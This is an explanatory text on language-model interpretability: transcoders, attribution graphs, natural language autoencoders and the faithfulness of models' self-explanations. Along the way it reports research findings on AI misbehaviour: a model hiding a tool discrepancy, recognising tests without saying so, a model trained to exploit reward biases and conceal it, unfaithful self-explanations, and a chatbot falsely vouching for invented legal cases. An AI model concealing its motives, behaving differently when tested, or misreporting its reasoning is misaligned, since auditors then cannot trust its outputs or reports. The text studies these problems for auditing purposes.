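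The training does not reward features for being readable. Many are readable anyway, but their labels are less certain than they look. Researchers usually check a label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Šekrst and Geld note that a label can pass this check because it names something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature responds to.

A sparse autoencoder breaks down a state of the network, but it doesn't show how one state leads to the next. Researchers use transcoders for that. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's information separately. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, again using only a few active features, so it can replace the MLP.

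Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

features at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(W × activation at layer ℓ)

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = sum of the contributions of features from layers 1 to ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and W holds parameters that the transcoder learns. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Only about a hundred features are active for each token.

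Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, excluding prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. Small errors add up across layers, so the researchers correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They copy the attention patterns from the original run and add "error nodes" that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's. The corrected version, called a local replacement model, matches the original's output on that prompt exactly. But the error nodes would guarantee this match however poor the transcoder was, so it is no evidence that the features work the way the original does.

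The researchers draw an attribution graph from the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The value of an arrow from one feature to another is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. With the attention patterns fixed, these effects add together, so the arrows into a feature account for all of its input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers therefore prune the graph, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and people sort the nodes by hand into groups with related meanings.

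### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the same group applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The model could instead have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

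The attribution graph suggested that the model reached "Austin" in two ways. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that pushes the model to name a capital city. This group and the Texas features together promoted "Austin". The other was a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that didn't go through Texas.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "name a capital" group largely unaffected, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "name a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the "name a capital" group but hardly affected the Texas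 features.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with features for California where those for Texas had been. Returning to the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step account predicts this, because changing the state should change the capital even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. If the model had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the answer should have stayed the same. The researchers also swapped in features for places other than American states, some of which had to be switched on more strongly to change the answer.

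This is good evidence that a step corresponding to "Texas" helps to produce the answer, but it is a looser test of faithfulness than the swaps in the three-unit network. Those swaps used only values that the units take for some real input. In Claude, the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength, which may put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. They also chose the size of that multiple. Some of the agreement inside the network was guaranteed, because their technique holds the activations in earlier layers fixed at the changed values, so certain direct effects have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mostly on changes in the model's output, which the method does not guarantee.

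Šekrst and Geld object more generally that researchers count a transcoder as faithful when its outputs match the original's, even though two quite different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The three-unit network shows that this can happen. But Ameisen and colleagues did more than compare outputs. They also changed features and checked whether the original model responded as the graph predicted, which it generally did in broad terms, with some deviations. Šekrst and Geld themselves treat the Dallas experiment as the best standard available, because "Sacramento" came from Claude and not from the surrogate. They also point out that the features the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder, so the method still depends on a surrogate, though less.

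### How much is left unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues reported in March 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight, by their own rough judgement, on about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Even in those cases, they say, the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The examples they published are successes, so the Dallas case shows the method working better than it usually does.

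This matters more to an auditor than to a researcher. A researcher who wants to know whether models ever reason in two steps can try several prompts and report the one that worked, but an auditor has to explain the particular decision that somebody has complained about. If the one-in-four success rate also holds for such decisions, which nobody has shown, she will have no usable account three times out of four.

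Some of the gaps are predictable. The graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt gives the N of the acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", and the 18-layer model adds "DAG". The graph connects each of the last three words to its letter, but "National" appears to have hardly any effect. The researchers suspect that it mainly influences the attention patterns, which the method doesn't cover. Error nodes are another gap, since they have no incoming arrows and nobody can interpret them.

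When researchers don't find a mechanism in a model, it can also be hard to tell whether the mechanism is absent or their tools missed it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the rhyming poems by Claude 3.5 Haiku that they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features.

No single percentage measures how much these tools leave out. The 50 per cent match applies to the 18-layer model, and the quarter of prompts applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method that describes activations in English, recover roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations at one layer. That last figure measures how well a description identifies a state, not how much of the model anyone has explained.

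### Several accounts of one network

All of this assumes there is one correct account to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and accept either case.

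The researchers searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they removed units and connections and found 85 parts of the network, called circuits, that could still compute XOR alone. They then asked which logic gate each unit in a circuit might be computing, and found an average of about 536 consistent ways to assign gates per circuit, 45,543 in total. In the algorithm-first search, they took two candidate procedures and looked for groups of units that passed every swap test. They found 159 ways of matching these procedures to the network, including perfect matches for both.

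The circuits only had to match the network's outputs, and the three-unit example shows that this is a weak test. The 159 matches are more troubling, because they had passed the swaps. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one algorithm-first account, and none had exactly one circuit-first account.

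Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that an explanation only has to be useful, and several accounts can be useful if they let people predict and control the network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Another reply is to prefer the simplest account, but this didn't single out one account in their experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit. They have more hope for stricter tests, which require an account to cover every state of the network and any omissions to be justified.

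Large models may also be different. When the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of accounts fell, though adding gates beyond the fourth made no clear difference. A language model uses its units for far more than four tasks, so it may allow fewer alternative accounts. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

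Two accounts of a network can match its output on every input and still differ on its intermediate steps. How much this matters depends on the question. If a loan applicant asks what would happen with a different postcode, both accounts give the same answer, because the question is only about outputs. But they can differ on whether the network computes something like "lives in a poor area" along the way. The applicant may not care about that, but an auditor looking for a hidden intermediate step will.

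### When a score for each input misleads

Many explanations people receive are much simpler than attribution graphs. A feature-attribution method gives each part of the input, such as an applicant's income, a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output. (Here "feature" means a part of the input, not a direction inside the network.) Two of the most popular methods are SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Researchers have used such methods in cancer diagnosis and clinical trial design.

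Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these two methods can do no better than guessing on questions people commonly use them to answer. The proof covers every method that is both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own effect.

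The problem arises even in a model with one feature. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant who earns £30,000 a score of 0.6, while the average for the comparison group is 0.5. A complete method has to give her income an attribution of 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1. The attribution is correct, but she could easily misread it as evidence that a higher income would raise her score. Any model with those two values would get the same attribution, including one whose score falls as income rises from £30,000.

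With more features, the proof uses the same freedom. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model that has both, because someone can adjust the model far away from her until the attribution comes out as required. So for any rule that reads the model's behaviour off the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. A rule that guarantees 80 per cent on one can guarantee at most 20 per cent on the other. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers at random can do just as well.

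This is a worst-case result over a wide range of possible models, so attributions might be more reliable on the models that training produces. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on standard datasets and tested whether an attribution showed that raising a feature would raise the output, or that the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the input, such as taking its slope, sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that even for a family of very simple curves, the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time.

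Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model directly, many times. The lender can answer the applicant's question about income without attribution, by rerunning the model with £31,000, £32,000 and so on. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead proposes scoring whole groups of features. It proves that scores for single features fail even on extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for group scores. Group scores could help where features act together, but readers would still have to know which question a group's score lets them answer.

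### Explanatory optimism

Better tools could close many of these gaps, but only if there is something inside the network that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this condition as a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable intelligence. The weak form covers only most of the intelligence's important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people plenty of time, good concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. They do not argue that the principle is true, and ask others to prove or refute it, but they do argue that interpretability research depends on at least the weak form.

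The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect what a model does but which nobody can translate into human terms. An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien, since people may be able to learn it.

To find evidence of an alien concept, researchers would have to show that a feature matters and that people can't learn it. They could show the first by changing the feature and watching the output, as in the Dallas experiment. The second is much harder to show. They could try a version of the novice's test for move 37, in which they give capable people many examples of the feature at work, the best available explanation and months to study, then ask them to predict when it will be active in new cases and what will happen if someone changes it. If people kept failing on many features that strongly affect the output, this would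 count heavily against the strong form. It would also count against the weak form if those features accounted for most of what the model does.

The results so far don't come close to such a test. A method that gives a satisfying account of a quarter of prompts may fail on the rest because the transcoder is poor, because the method ignores attention or because the concepts are alien, and the success rate doesn't separate these causes. A trend would be more informative. If transcoders kept getting more accurate while people could label a shrinking share of the important features in each new generation of models, poor tools would become a less and less plausible explanation for the failures.

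The strong form may be impossible to refute as it stands. It applies only to intelligences with "implicit explanatory knowledge" in some "explanatory complexity class", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the second term for others to define. Some restriction is reasonable, because a table of stored coin flips contains no general idea to understand. But without a definition, a defender could say that any incomprehensible network falls outside the class. For the weak form, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by how much of the variation in behaviour people can explain, but an account that covers 95 per cent of the variation could still miss the rare decisions that an auditor most needs to understand.

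The principle also leaves open what counts as understanding. David Wu thinks Go professionals gain their judgement mostly through practice. If that judgement counts as understanding, then people can understand at least some of what a superhuman program has learned, but they do so by training on the program's moves, not from an explanation of them.

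## Translating a network's internal states into sentences

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English, so nobody has to sort an attribution graph by hand or guess a label for each of its features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and the researchers can measure the error. This makes the method the most direct test so far of how much of an internal state fits into readable text.

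### From numbers to English and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with one token replaced by an activation, and generates a description of what the activation contains. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the description, but not the original activation or the text the target model was processing, and outputs a new list of numbers.

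If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training tries to reduce

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the average squared distance between the two. The researchers first rescale every activation to the same length, so only its direction matters. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with h as the right answer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest rebuilding error more likely. The researchers report the result as

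fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable. A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a token, and some early runs that began this way ended in garbled text even though the score rose. The researchers therefore give the verbalizer and reconstructor a warm start by first training them on activations paired with guesses from Claude Opus 4.5. Opus reads snippets of text, about 500,000 of them according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, and guesses what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. The warm start brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on the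 reconstruction error then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned in the warm start.

These scores make the reconstructions look a little better than they are, because they are based on squared distances. At a score of 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30 per cent of the variance. The typical distance between the original and the rebuilt activation is therefore about 55 per cent (√0.3) of the typical distance between an activation and the average.

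### How many bits fit

In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model for which the researchers released a trained autoencoder, the activation at one layer and one position is a list of 3,584 numbers. Descriptions must be under 500 tokens in the Claude versions. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that they average 130 tokens in the open versions.

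To compare the two in bits, we can assume that each number takes 16 bits and the vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens. If all tokens were equally likely, each would carry about 17 bits. Ordinary English carries much less per token, because earlier words make the next one partly predictable. Five bits per token is a rough but fairly generous estimate.

| | Bits | Activation is larger by |
|---|---|---|
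| Activation of 3,584 numbers | 57,344 | |
| 500 tokens, chosen freely | 8,500 | 7 times |
| 130 tokens, chosen freely | 2,210 | 26 times |
| 130 tokens of ordinary English | 650 | 88 times |

A description therefore can't be a copy of the activation. But 16 bits per number overstates how much there is to describe, since the last few digits probably make no difference to the model's output. The variance explained allows a fairer comparison. Suppose that the 3,584 numbers varied independently, each along a bell curve of the same width. By a standard result in information theory, explaining a fraction F of their variance would take at least

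(3,584 / 2) · log₂(1 / (1 − F)) bits

which is about 3,100 bits for F = 0.7. With 2,210 bits nobody could get past 0.57, and with 650 bits nobody could get past 0.22. Yet an autoencoder that Zhang and Turner trained for this model reached 0.70, as Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reports. If its descriptions were about as long as the released ones, the activations can't vary in this even way. Most of their variation must lie along a much smaller number of directions, and English must be reasonably good at specifying those. This is better news for explanation than the raw ratio of 88 to 1 suggests.

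An activation may also hold less than its size implies because the model's parameters are fixed, so the text it has read so far completely determines the activation. A prompt of 30 tokens can take at most 2⁵¹⁰ values, so the activation at its end can't carry more than 510 bits about the prompt, however many numbers the activation contains. The verbalizer could then quote the prompt, and the reconstructor could recompute the activation from the quote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from texts longer than the limit on descriptions, so the verbalizer couldn't quote everything, but they did see it quote some sentences word for word.

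Describing a whole conversation takes far more text than describing one activation. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens produces 28,000 activations, and describing each in 130 tokens would take about 2.7 million words. Much of that would be repetition, and an auditor doesn't need all of it. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions at a single layer of each of four models and searched them for ones about a particular threat, such as an instruction an attacker had hidden in a document. On three of their four datasets, describing 5 per cent of the token positions found the threat almost as often as describing all of them. They chose the positions from the layout of the chat, without looking inside the model. This works for an auditor who knows what kind of threat to look for.

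### Hidden codes and invented details

The verbalizer and reconstructor could in principle use a private code. If a trained verbalizer's descriptions had the words "rabbit" and "mouse" swapped, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activations, the activations and the score would be the same as before. But every description that mentioned either animal would mislead a human reader. Denamganaï proves more generally that any one-to-one relabelling of the texts leaves the score unchanged if the reconstructor reverses it. A high score alone therefore can't guarantee that the words have their usual meanings.

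To look for codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions without changing their meaning, by shuffling paragraphs, paraphrasing and translating into French. When the reconstructor rebuilt the activation from the altered text, the score fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow with training. Summarising a description in two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but a summary also removes information. In these models, then, the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

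Codes do appear in other experiments. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small models on invented stories in which every fact was known. In all five standard runs, the describing model and its reconstructor came to rely on false wording, which a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of. Denamganaï also swapped reconstructors, using two released autoencoders. Given Qwen's descriptions, a reconstructor from a different model family was no worse than Qwen's own at telling true accounts of a conversation from false ones. Gemma's own reconstructor did better than an outside one on Gemma's descriptions, but only when the accounts kept their original wording.

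False details are a much more common problem than codes. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted checkable claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compared them with the text Opus had been reading. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, one description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to look for themes and repeated claims.

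False claims did not become rarer during training, although reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which would favour true claims, but the difference was small and noisy. Dingeto reversed 1,517 specific claims one at a time in descriptions from the released Qwen autoencoder, and found that only about 2 per cent made a noticeable difference to the reconstructed activation. That is a lower bound, because when a topic was definitely present, the same kind of test detected it only 28 per cent of the time. Even so, the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the gist of a description.

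Zhang and Turner show that the score depends little on plausibility. They first trained one autoencoder on deliberately implausible guesses, and after full training it explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for the normal version. A language model judged 0.7 per cent of this autoencoder's claims plausible, against 7.6 per cent of the normal version's. The normal version had started at 21 per cent, so training on the rebuilding error made its descriptions less plausible.

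Researchers can reduce the errors by rewarding accuracy directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model check claims against the text during the last 50 rounds of training, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer became vague and hedged its claims. Such a judge can only check claims about the text, so nobody knows whether claims about the model's own processing improve too.

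### What the descriptions have helped to find

Despite these errors, the descriptions have given Anthropic's researchers useful leads. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked for the answer to a sum and told the model to run it through a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and was drawing on that result. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends in 91" already active while the model processed the question. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. The graph doesn't test this conclusion about deception.

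In another case, early versions of the same model sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before anything in the message that might have suggested it. The researchers then searched the training data and found faulty examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

The descriptions also suggest that Claude recognises tests without saying so. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of them referred to a test. By this measure, Claude showed awareness in 16 per cent of tests for destructive actions while coding, on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1 per cent of ordinary chatbot use. The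 rate fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and rose when they pushed the model's activations towards those of a prompt announcing a test.

These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't estimate how often Claude believes anything. Counting a hit at any one of 50 positions is arbitrary, and the method can miss obvious cases. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the descriptions picked up Claude's awareness of the test less often than Claude wrote about it openly, probably because few of the 50 positions fell near the relevant sentence.

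The auditing task had a known answer because researchers had built the motive in. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the models that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases and to hide this. An auditing agent, itself a Claude model, had to discover the motive. With the autoencoder and no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with under 3 per cent with other tools.

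This is a real improvement on a hard task, although most audits still failed. When the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the documents about the fictional study, searching worked well on its own and the descriptions added nothing. When it could search the data from every stage, it looked mainly in the later ones, and the descriptions did raise its success rate. The results also depended on the layer, since autoencoders for a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned particular biases but not the motive that connected them. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit, so it had also learned about the fictional study, and some of the mentions may have come from its own memory rather than from the activation. The source matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know what the model was computing at that moment, though not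 to one who only wants to find the motive.

### Finding a state and explaining what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that the rebuilding score measures the wrong thing, because a description can identify a state without correctly explaining what it does. They imagine a description of a state that becomes active on apologetic words such as "sorry", which adds that the model is using this state to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the mention of apologetic words. If somebody deleted the claim about breaking bad news, or wrote instead that the model is guessing the reader's social class, the reconstructor might rebuild the activation just as well.

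Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence that goes beyond the score, because they also edited descriptions and watched what the model did. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two, Δ, to the real activation h:

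new activation = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other endings were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the rebuilt "mouse" version did not work on Opus 4.6, though it did on Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

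This shows that the reconstructor can turn the word "mouse" into a change that makes the model write "mouse". It is weaker evidence that the model had been planning "rabbit", because the same push might produce "mouse" in a model with no plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number but included an instruction that rewarded even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and applied the difference in the same way, which made Claude give odd numbers more often than a random push of the same kind did. The word "penalized" doesn't name an odd number, so the change must have affected something that came before the choice.

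Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a more modest reading, in which the push works like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The model's response to this new information shows that the push can control its behaviour, but not that the original description was right about the state's role. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

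A control could help settle this. The description of the rabbit couplet also quoted a line about a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Researchers could change the jacket to a red one, apply the difference, and see whether the model starts writing about red jackets. If pushes based on invented claims work as well as pushes based on true ones, a successful push doesn't show that the claim behind it is true.

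Šekrst and Geld accept that a word like "penalized" can move the rebuilt activation, so explanatory words can affect the score. But they raise it by bringing the activation closer to the original, whether or not they are true. Šekrst and Geld recommend listing claims about what a state does separately, and treating each as a hypothesis until somebody has tested it by intervention. Anthropic already treats the descriptions as hypotheses, but they are hardest to test where it matters most, such as whether Claude believes that it is being tested, which nobody can observe. A state that only registered artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would have gone up and down in the same way when the researchers changed the prompts. An auditor might worry about such a state anyway, because a model could use it to behave differently in tests. To find out whether it does, she would need to change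 the state and measure the model's behaviour, however the state was described.

Denamganaï tested a related prediction by having a Qwen and a Gemma model read just under 100 existing chatbot conversations. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of parts of it, then made false versions by altering one or two claims. Other models had to pick out the true account, using either the description of an activation or the conversation itself. Denamganaï scaled their scores so that 0 per cent matched their performance with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100 per cent was perfect. The descriptions helped models recognise which conversation an account came from, with scores of 58 to 74 per cent for most methods on Qwen. But when a language model used the descriptions to separate true accounts from altered ones, it scored only 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent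 for Gemma, compared with 92 to 100 per cent when it used the conversation itself.

These accounts were about the content of conversations, so the result doesn't directly test claims about what a state does. But content is the easier case. If a description can't show which of two similar accounts of a conversation is right, people have little reason to trust it to distinguish between similar motives.

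### Reading the state or restating the prompt

The verbalizer is a capable language model that was trained on summaries of text. It might recover the topic of the prompt from the activation and then infer the model's likely reasoning from the topic alone. An auditor would gain little from this, since she can read the prompt herself. Denamganaï cites a study by Anurin, who concluded that the released autoencoders act largely as summarisers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would do well on most of their measures.

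The cleanest test of this worry keeps the text the same and changes the model. Torrielli and colleagues used copies of four open models that had been further trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", "ship" or "snow", without ever saying it. They gave each copy the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and described its internal states using verbalizers trained only on the original models. At positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the model's own secret word 12 to 25 per cent of the time, and another model's word at most 2.8 per cent. A verbalizer that only restated the prompt could not have produced this difference.

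Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, got similar results by subtracting the original model's activation from the altered model's and describing the difference. This revealed the secret word for most of the models and worked best at positions before the user's message began. They also added and subtracted the activations of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". No text had produced the resulting activation, so the descriptions could not be restating an input. They still named the expected word, here "queen", in 80 to 87 per cent of cases, and hardly ever named the subtracted word.

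Bazzani and Mossing studied the question using facts that a model seems to encode but can't readily output. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book, or the native language of somebody writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. This suggests that the descriptions can reveal useful information that is missing from the model's direct answers. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the text alone, so the descriptions aren't the only way to get this information.

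The same worry applies more strongly to activation oracles, which answer a question about an activation instead of describing it freely, because the question supplies a hint. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can simply guess. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists the main problems as invented answers, vagueness and the possibility that the oracle is merely restating the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction.

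An oracle's failure to mention a concept is hard to interpret too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that some oracles failed to name a concept after further training, even though a simple classifier could still find it in the oracles' own activations. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to make errors easier to trace by using two models. One reconstructs the original text from the activation, and the other answers questions using only that reconstruction. This method recovered both gist and details better than the oracles they tested. But its goal is to restate the text, so it can't reveal what the model under study did with that text.

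The secret-word experiments show that descriptions can contain information that isn't in the prompt, but a secret word only identifies something in the model. Denamganaï also looked for what caused a model's answer. Qwen and Gemma models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Rerunning each question without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. For comparison, Denamganaï used the same kind of hint to point to the answer the model would have given anyway, so that the two prompts looked alike.

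A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, could partly tell these cases apart. Given one case of each kind, it ranked them correctly 72 or 73 per cent of the time for Qwen and 76 to 87 per cent for Gemma, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So the activation contained information about whether the hint had mattered. But none of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due.

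Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and their improvements to the method did not help. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe counts against that explanation, at least for the models and questions Denamganaï tested. In that experiment, it seems more likely that the information was present but training did little to make the verbalizer mention it. Denamganaï read only the descriptions from the position just before the answer, so descriptions from elsewhere in the prompt might have mentioned the hint.

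## Whether a model's account of its own reasoning is true

An auditor who cannot find the cause of a decision in a model's activations could ask the model to explain it. A model can write an explanation after it answers or a reasoning trace before it answers. Only the trace can influence the answer, so it may be part of the computation as well as a description of it.

### Explanations written after the answer

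Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the network does this along two parallel routes, one that estimates the sum roughly and one that works out the last digit exactly. Combining them gives the answer, since a sum between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 must be 95. But when asked how it got 95, the model describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

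Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add on its own. Training rewarded it for correct sums and for writing about sums as a person would, but nothing in training checked whether its explanations matched its method. The schoolbook account is false as a description of what the network did, but a reader can still follow it to confirm that 95 is correct.

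In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's explanation of an earlier output cannot reflect the process that produced that output. To explain it, the model runs again and predicts more tokens, and Sarkar holds that it cannot consult the parameters or activations behind the first output. He calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

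He is right that nothing guarantees a faithful answer, but the claim about access is too strong. When a language model writes an explanation in the same conversation, its layers draw on the activations at earlier positions, including those where it worked out the sum, so some of the original computation is still available. The addition case doesn't show whether the model was unable to use this information or had never learned to.

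Sarkar's practical warning doesn't depend on this point. He recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were and could be found in reputable legal databases. A search of those databases would have shown that the cases didn't exist. Sarkar wants chatbots to offer evidence that users can check, such as links to sources, and to warn users that the reasons a model gives for its output are not a record of how it produced that output.

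### The hint test

Anthropic needed an attribution graph to catch the false account of addition, and researchers can't draw and interpret one for every answer. Most studies of reasoning traces use a cheaper test that needs no access to the network's internals:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the same question again, but add a cue that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
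3. If the model now answers D, treat the cue as the cause, since nothing else in the prompt has changed.
4. Read the second trace and see whether it acknowledges the cue.

The score is the share of changed answers for which the trace acknowledges the cue. A trace that gives only chemical reasons for D fails, even if the chemistry is good, because the model would have chosen B without the professor's cue. The test covers only the cue that the researcher planted, so a trace that passes could still misdescribe the rest of the model's reasoning.

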